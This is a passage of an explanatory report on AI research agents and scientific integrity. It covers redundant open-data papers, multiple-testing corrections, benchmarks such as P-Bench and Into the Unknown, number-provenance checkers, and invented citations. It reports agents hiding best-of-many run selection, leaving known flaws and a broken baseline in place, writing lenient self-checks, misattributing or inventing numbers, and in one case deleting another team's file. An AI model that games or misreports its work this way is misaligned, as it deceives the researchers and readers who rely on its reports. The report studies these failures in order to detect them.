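Journals also published the same finding repeatedly. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same main factor and outcome as at least one other paper. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

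### Why many tests produce false findings

Suppose an analyst tests 20 variables that have no connection with depression, and counts a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the analyst publishes only that result, readers see one significant association and none of the 19 failures.

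The analyst can also run many tests on a single variable. The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 periods of one or more consecutive surveys, and testing men, women and everyone in each period makes 165 analyses. These analyses share many of the same people, so the risk of a false positive rises more slowly than in the formula.

The usual remedy is to demand smaller p-values when there are more tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. With ten tests, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on:

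| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.050 | No |

The analyst finds the last result in the ranking that is within its limit, here the fourth, and keeps it and every result before it. This includes the third result, even though it misses its own limit. Six results were below 0.05 before the correction, and four remain. If the tests are independent, the method keeps the expected share of false findings among accepted results at or below 5%.

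That guarantee depends on a complete list of tests. If the analyst hides the four results above 0.05, the list has only six tests, and the limit for the sixth becomes 0.05. Its p-value of 0.038 is now within the limit, so all six survive.

### The depression papers

Depression was the most common outcome, studied in 28 papers, none of which corrected for multiple tests. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the 28 p-values together, only 13 associations with depression remained significant. These included dental health, blood cadmium and vitamin C in the diet, but not the Mediterranean diet or serum albumin.

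The number of associations that remain significant after correction depends heavily on the method. Suchak and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is valid however the tests are related to one another. It divides each threshold of the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or about 3.9. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28 associations, because the largest p-value was 0.044 and the threshold for the largest of 28 p-values is 0.05. It was bound to keep them all because the search accepted only papers with significant results.

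Neither method can account for tests that nobody published. If the 28 p-values were the smallest from 700 tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the 13th smallest would be about 0.0009, and its value of 0.002 would exceed that limit. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine the true number of tests. Their analysis is good evidence that many of these findings are fragile, but 15 out of 28 is not an estimate of how many are false.

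An association can also survive any correction for multiple testing and still mislead because of confounding. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that linked low vitamin D to depression in NHANES. In a more thorough analysis of the survey, the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could reliably get enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the thorough one had two.

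Some analyses also produce p-values that are too small. NCHS (2026), the government statistics centre that runs NHANES, warns that the survey samples people in clusters from selected areas. People in the same area tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 people chosen at random across the country. Ordinary regression code does not account for this, so it overstates the precision of the result, and it runs without a warning. An agent that uses such code can have a false-positive rate above one in 20 even if it reports every test.

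### The same pattern in other health data

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, extended the search to 36 health and biomedical datasets. They used the number of papers published from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the number in later years, then compared the forecast with the number published. For nine datasets, the number of papers exceeded the forecast by more than its margin of error. Journals published 23,005 papers using those nine datasets in 2025, about 11,600 more than forecast.

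The number of NHANES papers increased 2.4-fold between 2022 and 2025. The increase was 2.3-fold for MIMIC, 5.6-fold for the US register of suspected drug side effects, and 17-fold for CDC WONDER, a public source of American death statistics. Papers that mentioned genomics, the comparison group, increased only 1.4-fold.

Titles also became more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of CDC WONDER titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025. This suggests that authors were following a template, but a paper with a standard title can still be correct. Spick and colleagues counted papers without assessing each one, so the 11,600 extra papers can't all be assumed to be bad. Some datasets also grew in ways that attract legitimate research, such as when UK Biobank released new data.

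### What is known about AI's part

The NHANES surge began before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so chatbots did not start it, although many people blame them because of the timing. The number of papers in Suchak and colleagues' search tripled from 11 in 2021 to 33 in 2022, and then grew at a similar rate. Chatbots may have helped to sustain this growth.

Other causes were already in place. Software for downloading NHANES data existed by 2019, and academics in many countries need publications to advance their careers. Paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell authorship, serve this demand. Of the 316 papers from 2021 onwards, 292 had a main author in China, compared with two of the 25 earlier ones. But most of the growth in papers using TriNetX, a commercial network of hospital records, came from the United States.

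Good evidence shows that AI can make papers of this kind easier to produce. Maupin and colleagues had language models reword published NHANES papers, and altered the numbers to imitate a slightly different cohort. Each of the three fake papers took about two hours. A leading plagiarism checker found no more than 5% overlap with any single source, which is within the range publishers usually consider harmless. The researchers still had to correct errors by hand, and they did not test whether an editor would accept the papers.

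Nobody has shown how many of the published papers were made this way. Traces of AI in the text can't settle the question, because most biomedical papers now contain them. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) describes a preprint by Holzwarth and colleagues that found signs of AI-assisted writing in 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025. Their method cannot distinguish a paper in which AI corrected one sentence from a paper that AI wrote entirely. Spick and colleagues could not separate paper mills from individuals using language models. None of these studies shows that research agents, as opposed to chatbots or ordinary scripts, produced any of the papers.

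### How publishers responded

Publishers have responded mostly by restricting submissions. Frontiers, which published 22% of the papers in the first NHANES study, now requires studies that only analyse public datasets to add new experiments or data from the authors' own institution. It rejected more than 12,000 such manuscripts in one year, over 3,000 of them on NHANES, according to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of MedPage Today's reporting.

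Accounts differ on the policy at PLOS, a non-profit publisher. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, write that both publishers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES. In its announcement, PLOS describes common standards for the research question and the age of the data, and asks for a completed reporting checklist.

Requiring new data blocks formulaic papers, but also careful studies by researchers who can't afford to collect any. The Journal of Global Health chose a less drastic approach and asks authors to explain five aspects of their analysis. Rumi Chunara, who sometimes uses public data in her own research, told *Science* that such checklists take a lot of time but "make for good-quality work", according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. The time they take may have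 helped deter formulaic papers. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) points out that AI can now write the explanations too.

NCHS is keeping the data public, as US law requires by default, and leaves oversight to analysts and publishers. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) point out in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* that open data let others check suspicious papers but can also be used to produce more of them.

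### How well agents test a single hypothesis

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often agents get a single statistical test right. It is built from 425 published or textbook analyses in medicine, biology and economics. For each task, the agent receives a question and a dataset. It has to choose a test, run it, report the p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

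One task was to test whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher share of cancer cells. A few extreme tumours create a strong association in an ordinary linear regression, but the association disappears in a rank-based test, which limits their influence. GPT-5.4 noticed the extreme values, used linear regression anyway and reported a discovery.

P-Bench gives two scores, one for the conclusion alone and a stricter one for the conclusion and p-value together. The stricter score requires a p-value reasonably close to the reference. For example, if the reference is 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 passes. Hard tasks involve methods that need careful specification, such as the Cox model, or data with deliberately added faults. The table gives the average success rate of a single run.

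| Model | Easy: conclusion | Easy: conclusion and p-value | Hard: conclusion | Hard: conclusion and p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B (the same Qwen model after training) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

A score of 58% on the hard tasks is poor, because guessing would get half of the conclusions right. Some of the low scores on p-values may be unfair, because two defensible methods can give different values and P-Bench counts as correct only answers near the published one. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

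Fisher-R1 shows how much training can help. Miao and colleagues generated 8,642 practice tasks with simulated data and known answers. They first trained the model to imitate 3,851 successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the Moorfields test. They then had it attempt tasks itself and gave it a higher reward the closer its p-value was to the correct one. After training, this small model, which anyone can download, performed about as well as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 still drew more correct conclusions on the easy tasks.

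Much of the improvement from training came from fewer runs breaking down. Miao and colleagues compared one run per task before and after training, using a smaller version of the model. Fully correct answers rose from 124 to 212 out of 425, and operational failures fell from 185 to 36. The trained model is clearly better, but the remaining failures, which are silent, rose from 116 to 177.

### Different answers from the same data

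Miao and colleagues ran each agent three times on every task, and the runs often disagreed. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the correct conclusion in 58.3% of runs, but at least one of its three runs was correct on 68.0% of the tasks. These figures imply that it had both right and wrong runs on 15% to 29% of the hard tasks. P-Bench counts a run without a readable answer as incorrect, which may explain a few of the wrong runs.

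In the Moorfields test, the main danger was that separate runs shared the same error. Disagreement between runs creates a different danger, because a researcher who dislikes the first answer can run the agent again. If the second run finds a significant effect, its code and tables will look as complete as if it had been the only run. The researcher might even believe that the first run was faulty.

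Agents also make such selections themselves. In InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen on machine-learning research rather than medicine, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although the records of their work show that they knew. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow.

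Reporting only the best of many runs can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average by chance. An agent working on the lactate study could do the same, with every number in the paper still traceable to a real run, by splitting the patients into training and test groups in 20 random ways and reporting only the split with the highest concordance.

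P-Bench does not test for selective reporting, because each task has a single hypothesis and the agents never have to correct for multiple tests. An agent could do well on P-Bench and still report only the best of 20 analyses.

### Reporting every analysis

Agents could also make selective reporting less common. Human analysts often present one version of an analysis partly because running and describing 165 versions takes too long. An agent can run them all overnight and plot every estimate, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If a blood index is linked to diabetes only in the 2017–2020 data, the plot shows it clearly.

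An agent could likewise test all the plausible NHANES variables for depression in one study, correct for the full number of tests, and publish the null results along with the positive ones. Suchak and colleagues note that one group studying 28 factors together could reach quite different conclusions from 28 groups that each study one. Spick and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that journals could treat simple associations in open data as already available to anyone and stop publishing them as papers.

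Agents also make it easy to retest a finding on separate data. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated variables in the surveys up to 2008 and accepts only those that are also significant in later ones, each has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests. The chance of at least one false positive among the 20 falls from 64% to about 5%. This works only if nobody looks at the later data while choosing the variables. Retesting also doesn't remove confounding. If people with too little to eat have both low vitamin D and more depression, the association will probably reappear in every survey.

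Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. A multiverse analysis that includes versions with data leakage, or versions that ignore the survey's clusters, mixes invalid estimates with valid ones. The list of analyses must also be complete, but the agents in InnovationEval left their selection out of their reports or barely mentioned it. A count of analyses is therefore more reliable if it comes from the software that runs the agent's code than from the agent's account.

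## The Into the Unknown benchmark: reported numbers that do not match the work

An agent can analyse the data correctly and still report the wrong number. The best evidence for this comes from physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning, not from medicine.

These errors should arise in the same way in clinical research. A clinical analysis also produces files full of similar numbers, such as a hazard ratio for each model and patient group, and an agent has to pick the right one for every sentence. The error rates will probably differ, because the agents in the main test had to develop and try out new methods, often for many hours, and a survival analysis on a clean dataset is easier to report. In the Moorfields test, the agent copied its figures correctly in nearly all runs.

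### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 ideas that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One was to measure how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet.

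Nine agents worked on all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, the new idea, and the full list of conditions. It had to submit a paper with its own code and logs. The agents could use the internet and had no time limit. If an agent stopped too early, the researchers restarted it, up to five times.

An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then graded each of the 135 submissions four times. In an integrity check, it assessed whether the paper described the work honestly, for example whether its numbers came from the logs. It also assessed whether the submission was complete and whether the result met the scientist's conditions. To pass a check, a paper had to pass every question in it.

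Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. One of the 21 was also complete, and none of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions.

The strict pass mark doesn't explain most of the failures. When Lee and colleagues lowered it to 90% of the questions, the other six agents still had no passes. The original mark did make passing harder, since the integrity check had about 18 questions per paper and even small failure rates add up over that many, as they do over the 17 steps of data-to-paper.

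The most common fault, found in 90 of the 135 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work the agent had not done. Many of the mismatches were small. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who reanalysed the judge's verdicts, cite a paper that reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten repeat runs where the agent had done nine. Only two papers presented values typed into the code as if they had been computed.

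Some agents checked their work and still missed that it was incomplete. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of experiments from the same script. The check reported "41/41" runs finished, although four planned experiments had never started. A clinical agent could make the same mistake if it planned separate analyses for men and women, left women out of the script, and then checked the output against the script instead of the plan. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

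### How much depends on the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the most successful agent, so it may have favored its own papers. To check, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same questions. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Claude alone passed seven papers, and GPT-6 Astra alone passed one.

Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then those by models with downloadable weights. Bias in the official judge therefore probably does not explain OpenAI's lead. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers this could be chance.

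The number of passes is much less certain than the ranking. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate. Claude graded most of the 30 papers only once, but its verdicts are not very stable, and a single changed answer is enough to turn a pass into a fail. When Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude did so for 69.2%.

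Lee and colleagues also compared the official judge's verdicts with 41 opinions from the scientists on whether an agent's paper had reached its goal, and the judge agreed with all 41. This is good evidence for that part of the scoring, but little evidence about the integrity check, because the scientists were not asked to trace numbers back to the logs.

Judges that read only the paper are a weaker safeguard. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text, then asked three language models to review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one wrong number, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, the scores from two reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by more than that. An agent that revises its paper until the score stops rising would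 gain little by correcting the numbers.

Agents may also rely too heavily on favourable reviews of their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a July 2026 test in which agents worked on two unpublished machine-learning projects. They completed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. R&D World reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of several AI review tools and cited its approval in their final reports.

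### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number without support could be a fabrication, meaning that the agent never computed it. It could also be a misattribution: the agent computed the number, but for a different experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand to find out which is more common. Of these, 45 were settings or other values that were not results. The remaining 211 divided as follows:

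| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files support the number as described | 158 |
| The value is in the files, but for something else | 47 |
| The value is not in the files | 6 |

After correcting for the extra easy-to-trace numbers in the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but described something other than what the paper reported. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, it credited the new method with the score of the method that the new one was meant to beat. It also reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs.

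One case is harder to explain as a mix-up. A paper gave the cost of a method as 1.57 times the original, but the only 1.57 in the files was a timer reading in seconds. Result files can contain thousands of values, so an invented number will often match one of them by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often this happens by changing real numbers slightly so that they were wrong. About 88% of the changed numbers appeared somewhere in the files, almost the same share as the unsupported numbers (47 of 53).

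Some of the 47 could therefore be inventions that happened to match. Misattribution is much more likely when the value belongs to a closely related result, such as the score of the competing method. The six missing numbers aren't necessarily inventions, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper. The labels show that misattribution is common, but the exact split between misattribution and invention is uncertain.

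### A clinical example

Suppose an agent doing the lactate study fits one model with lactate and one without it. It builds the models on training patients and tests them on others. Its files contain these results:

| Patients and variables | Concordance |
|---|---|
| Test; age, infection | 0.71 |
| Test; age, infection, lactate | 0.74 |
| Training; age, infection, lactate | 0.81 |

The agent then writes that lactate raised the concordance in test patients from 0.71 to 0.81, an improvement of 0.10. The true improvement is 0.03. The code is correct and the agent invented nothing, but a doctor reading the paper would conclude that the blood test adds about three times as much as it does.

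The simplest automatic check, searching the files for 0.81, would find it. In the labelled samples, such searches accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. The links in data-to-paper have the same weakness.

### How a checker can use context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for provenance, the record that links a reported number to the data, code and run that produced it. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label each matching value in the files:

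score = shared words / (√all distinct words × √words in the paper's context)

Suppose the words that count in the paper are "lactate", "concordance", "test" and "patients". The label for 0.81 consists of "training", "age", "infection", "lactate" and "concordance". Two of the seven distinct words are shared, so the score is 2 / (√7 × √4) ≈ 0.38. If the agent had correctly written 0.74, three of six distinct words would match, for a score of 0.61. Both scores are above the minimum of 0.12, so both numbers pass this part.

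The checker then tries up to ten decoys, nearby values that differ by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place. It certifies a number only if no decoy scores as high. One decoy for 0.81 is 0.71, which appears in the files with the words "test" and "concordance" and scores 0.41, so the checker does not certify 0.81. None of the decoys for 0.74, the correct number, is in the files, so the checker would certify it.

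The check worked here partly by luck. If the model without lactate had had a concordance of 0.70, no decoy would have matched any entry, and the checker would have certified 0.81. It examines only entries with the reported value or a decoy value, so it cannot detect that an entry with a different value fits the sentence better.

The checker still did well on the 211 hand-labelled numbers. It certified 85 of them, and 78 of those had proper support. Its main weakness is that it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper.

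The checker left 126 of the labelled results uncertified, but 80 of them were properly supported, so a number it can't verify may still be true. Many of those 80 came from sentences with a lot of numbers or from files with a lot of similar results. Clinical papers often give a hazard ratio, a confidence interval and a p-value in one sentence, so the checker's coverage could be even lower in medicine.

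The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence the human labellers had seen. It accepted 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Requiring both to accept a number worked well. In the part of the sample not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were supported.

### Recomputing each number

Nguyen and Bagci's PaperAnchor avoids the search. Whenever the agent writes a number, it must also write a few lines of code, called a recipe, that calculate the number from the raw data. A program runs the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the number in the paper. The recipe may not contain the answer or read a file that the agent created during the writing session.

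In the lactate example, a correct recipe would load the predictions for the test patients and return about 0.74. The program would flag 0.81 as a mismatch and give the agent the calculated value.

To test this, the researchers drew 300 numbers at random from papers that agents had revised. Two language models separately checked the numbers against the raw data and agreed on 13 errors. The recipes caught 12 of these, while a search of stored values caught one. Both methods also flagged about one in eight or nine correct numbers, so a flagged number needs a second check before it is rejected.

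The recipes fail when the agent calculates a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. In one paper, the agent reported 14 data series when only 12 were distinct, and its recipe also counted 14. If the lactate agent mistakenly attributed 0.81 to the test patients, its recipe might load the training patients too, and the wrong number would pass.

When the check runs matters a great deal. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise them:

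| Check | Errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 |
| Available if the agent chose to run it | 3.0 |
| Automatic after every edit | 0 |

When the instructions told the agent not to weaken the headline results, the automatic check also removed every planted error that favoured the paper's own method. This was a favourable test for the check, because every planted error replaced a number that already had a correct recipe.

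In the PaperAnchor study, about 4% of the numbers that agents had added were wrong. In the last group of numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, about three in ten lacked support. The PaperAnchor agents worked from finished results and did not have to run long experiments. Their numbers also counted as correct if someone could recompute them, even if the agent had never saved them. A clinical study on an existing dataset probably falls between these two cases.

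### Rerunning the code is not enough

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, a system that checks the whole project behind a paper. It lists the paper's claims, reads the code to see whether it does what the paper describes, and then reruns the experiments.

The researchers started with 188 machine-learning projects carried out by agents. They could not check 92 of them, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. People audited the other 96 to establish the right answers and found a problem in the code or its description in 28. The most common problem was a method that differed substantially from the one in the report, followed by data leakage.

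A rerun reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but eight of these were among the 28 with problems. A rerun can confirm that the code produces a number, but someone still has to read the code to learn what the number means. The Moorfields analyses that wrongly included the injection count would presumably pass a rerun too.

One audited project concerned a standard test for methods that estimate treatment effects. The test is based on data from a trial in premature infants. The agent credited an improvement to one technique, but the code used another. Running the code would not have revealed the mismatch, because it ran normally.

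ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the rerun for 71% of the projects, compared with 35% for a general coding agent. Its scores imply that it caught 23 of the 28 faulty projects and wrongly flagged the code of 16 sound ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which projects a person should read first, but not for rejecting a paper.

Outsiders often lack what they need to rerun a study. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of the systems it covers release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and run records. Researchers also often can't share hospital data.

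### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked at a wider range of mismatches. They gave eight agents 100 research tasks each, based mostly on recent papers, and sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 patterns. An LLM judge with access to all the files labelled most of the failures. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, 85% of the failures the judge reported were real, and it found 81% of the failures the experts found.

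| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its work and reported the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| The paper claimed too much and hid negative results | 78.1% |
| The code did not follow the method in the paper | 72.1% |
| No run supported a claim in the paper | 60.5% |

The 82.5% figure warrants some caution because it belongs to a group of patterns that Fei and colleagues consider less reliable. But Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour in the records of their 64 runs. In 34 runs, the agent saw that it had not met a requirement and carried on or just noted the shortfall.

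In one of the 800 runs, an agent developing a method to forecast the energy use of heating and cooling systems found that the method it was comparing against was broken. A one-line change would have fixed that method, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with the comparison. Every number in such a paper could pass the provenance checker.

Another agent had to search for the best design for correcting errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search but by default skipped it and returned a stored answer. A rerun would therefore reproduce the result exactly, even though the program had not calculated it.

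The agents differed most in how often they invented results. This happened in three of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 with Qwen3.7 Max. But unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. Better models may therefore invent fewer results without becoming much better at checking the finished paper against their own files.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

The results from *Into the Unknown* suggest that newer models help. The table's last column gives the average share of a paper's numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified, based on the 99 papers it could process.

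| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 17% |

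GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three measures, though the checker could process only four of its papers. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the judge's questions, far more than earlier Claude models, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Only two or three of the judge's questions per paper were about where numbers came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent may report its main results correctly and be less careful with the rest, but they have not tested this.

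Overstated results also remain a problem. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Owen and Bye report that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no and warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

Rates of outright cheating look much better for the leading models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Rates were far higher for Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

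These rates are a poor guide to whether a paper's numbers are right. Cheating here means taking a forbidden or harmful shortcut to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using. An agent that takes a concordance from the wrong row hasn't cheated in this sense.

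The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about one in 25 runs, but 11 of its 15 papers failed the integrity check. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, yet it had the second-highest number of papers that passed the integrity check. *Into the Unknown* does not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and their low cheating rates do not show how well their papers match their work.

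## Invented references in published biomedical papers

Outsiders can rarely check a paper's numbers without the authors' files, but anyone can check whether a cited article exists. Invented references are therefore one of the few errors linked to AI that researchers have counted across the published literature. The counts cover papers of every kind, and nobody knows how many of them involved a research agent. But an agent that writes its own literature review can also invent references, because it runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot.

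### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, The Lancet published a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. They screened open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 for fabricated references, using PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the 2,471,758 papers contained 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

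CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a system checked references for fabrication. The system looked up each reference's identifier and compared the title and other details on record with those in the reference. A series of filters then removed false alarms, such as abbreviated titles. The system searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded an ordinary error if it found the article under another identifier, and counted the reference as fabricated if it found nothing.

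This left 4,046 references flagged as invented, in 2,810 papers. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of them probably exist. If these false alarms were spread evenly over all the papers, there would be 1.5 per 10,000 papers. They could make up a large part of the low rate in 2023, but they can't account for the rise since then.

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
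|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

One in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, and those 36 papers contained 57 invented references, an average of 1.6 each. Both the share of papers with invented references and the average number per affected paper have risen since 2023, when that average was about 1.1.

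Most of the 2,810 papers (2,564) had only one or two invented references. At the other extreme, a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery had 18 among the 30 references that the system could check. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types of paper. Reviews cite more articles, so the risk per reference may be no higher. The difference still matters because doctors often read a review instead of the studies behind it.

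When researchers checked, publishers had not corrected, retracted or taken other action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had acted on about 45. Many of the others were less than a year old, but more time does not guarantee a correction. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a pharmaceutical paper from November 2025 that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of the site's founders. The journal had not updated the paper a year later.

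### A second count with a much higher result

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to estimate the share of invented references in four archives, including a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. Some genuine references match no database record, for example because a title was misread. The researchers measured the rate of unmatched references before chatbots came into use and counted any later excess as invented. In PubMed Central, this excess reached 0.27% of references by August 2025.

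The Lancet rate for the end of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of the references checked, and the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is about 20 times as high. Part of the gap arises because the Lancet team used strict filters and left out references without a PubMed identifier. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were invented, but not how many invented references it missed. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues assumes that innocent mismatches stayed as common as before, so it would be too high if they had become more common. It also can't show which individual references are invented. Both studies found that the rate rose steeply from mid-2024, but the true level is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

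### What the timing suggests

The Lancet study does not establish the cause. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible sources, and say that changes in which journals the archive covers may have contributed. One pattern looks like the work of a paper mill. The same two authors appear on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 invented references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. These explanations overlap, because a paper mill can also use a chatbot.

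The timing of the steep rise fits AI use only loosely. The researchers argue that it fits because language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so they expected AI-assisted papers to appear from mid-2024. But a paper written with ChatGPT in its first winter could have come out by the summer of 2023, a year before the rise. Authors may have been slow to adopt the tools. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with later tools that search the web and add citations automatically, but they did not test this.

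The stronger evidence comes from arXiv, which mainly hosts papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. Papers there whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. AI is therefore likely a major cause, though the analysis did not cover medical papers.

### How a model writes a reference that does not exist

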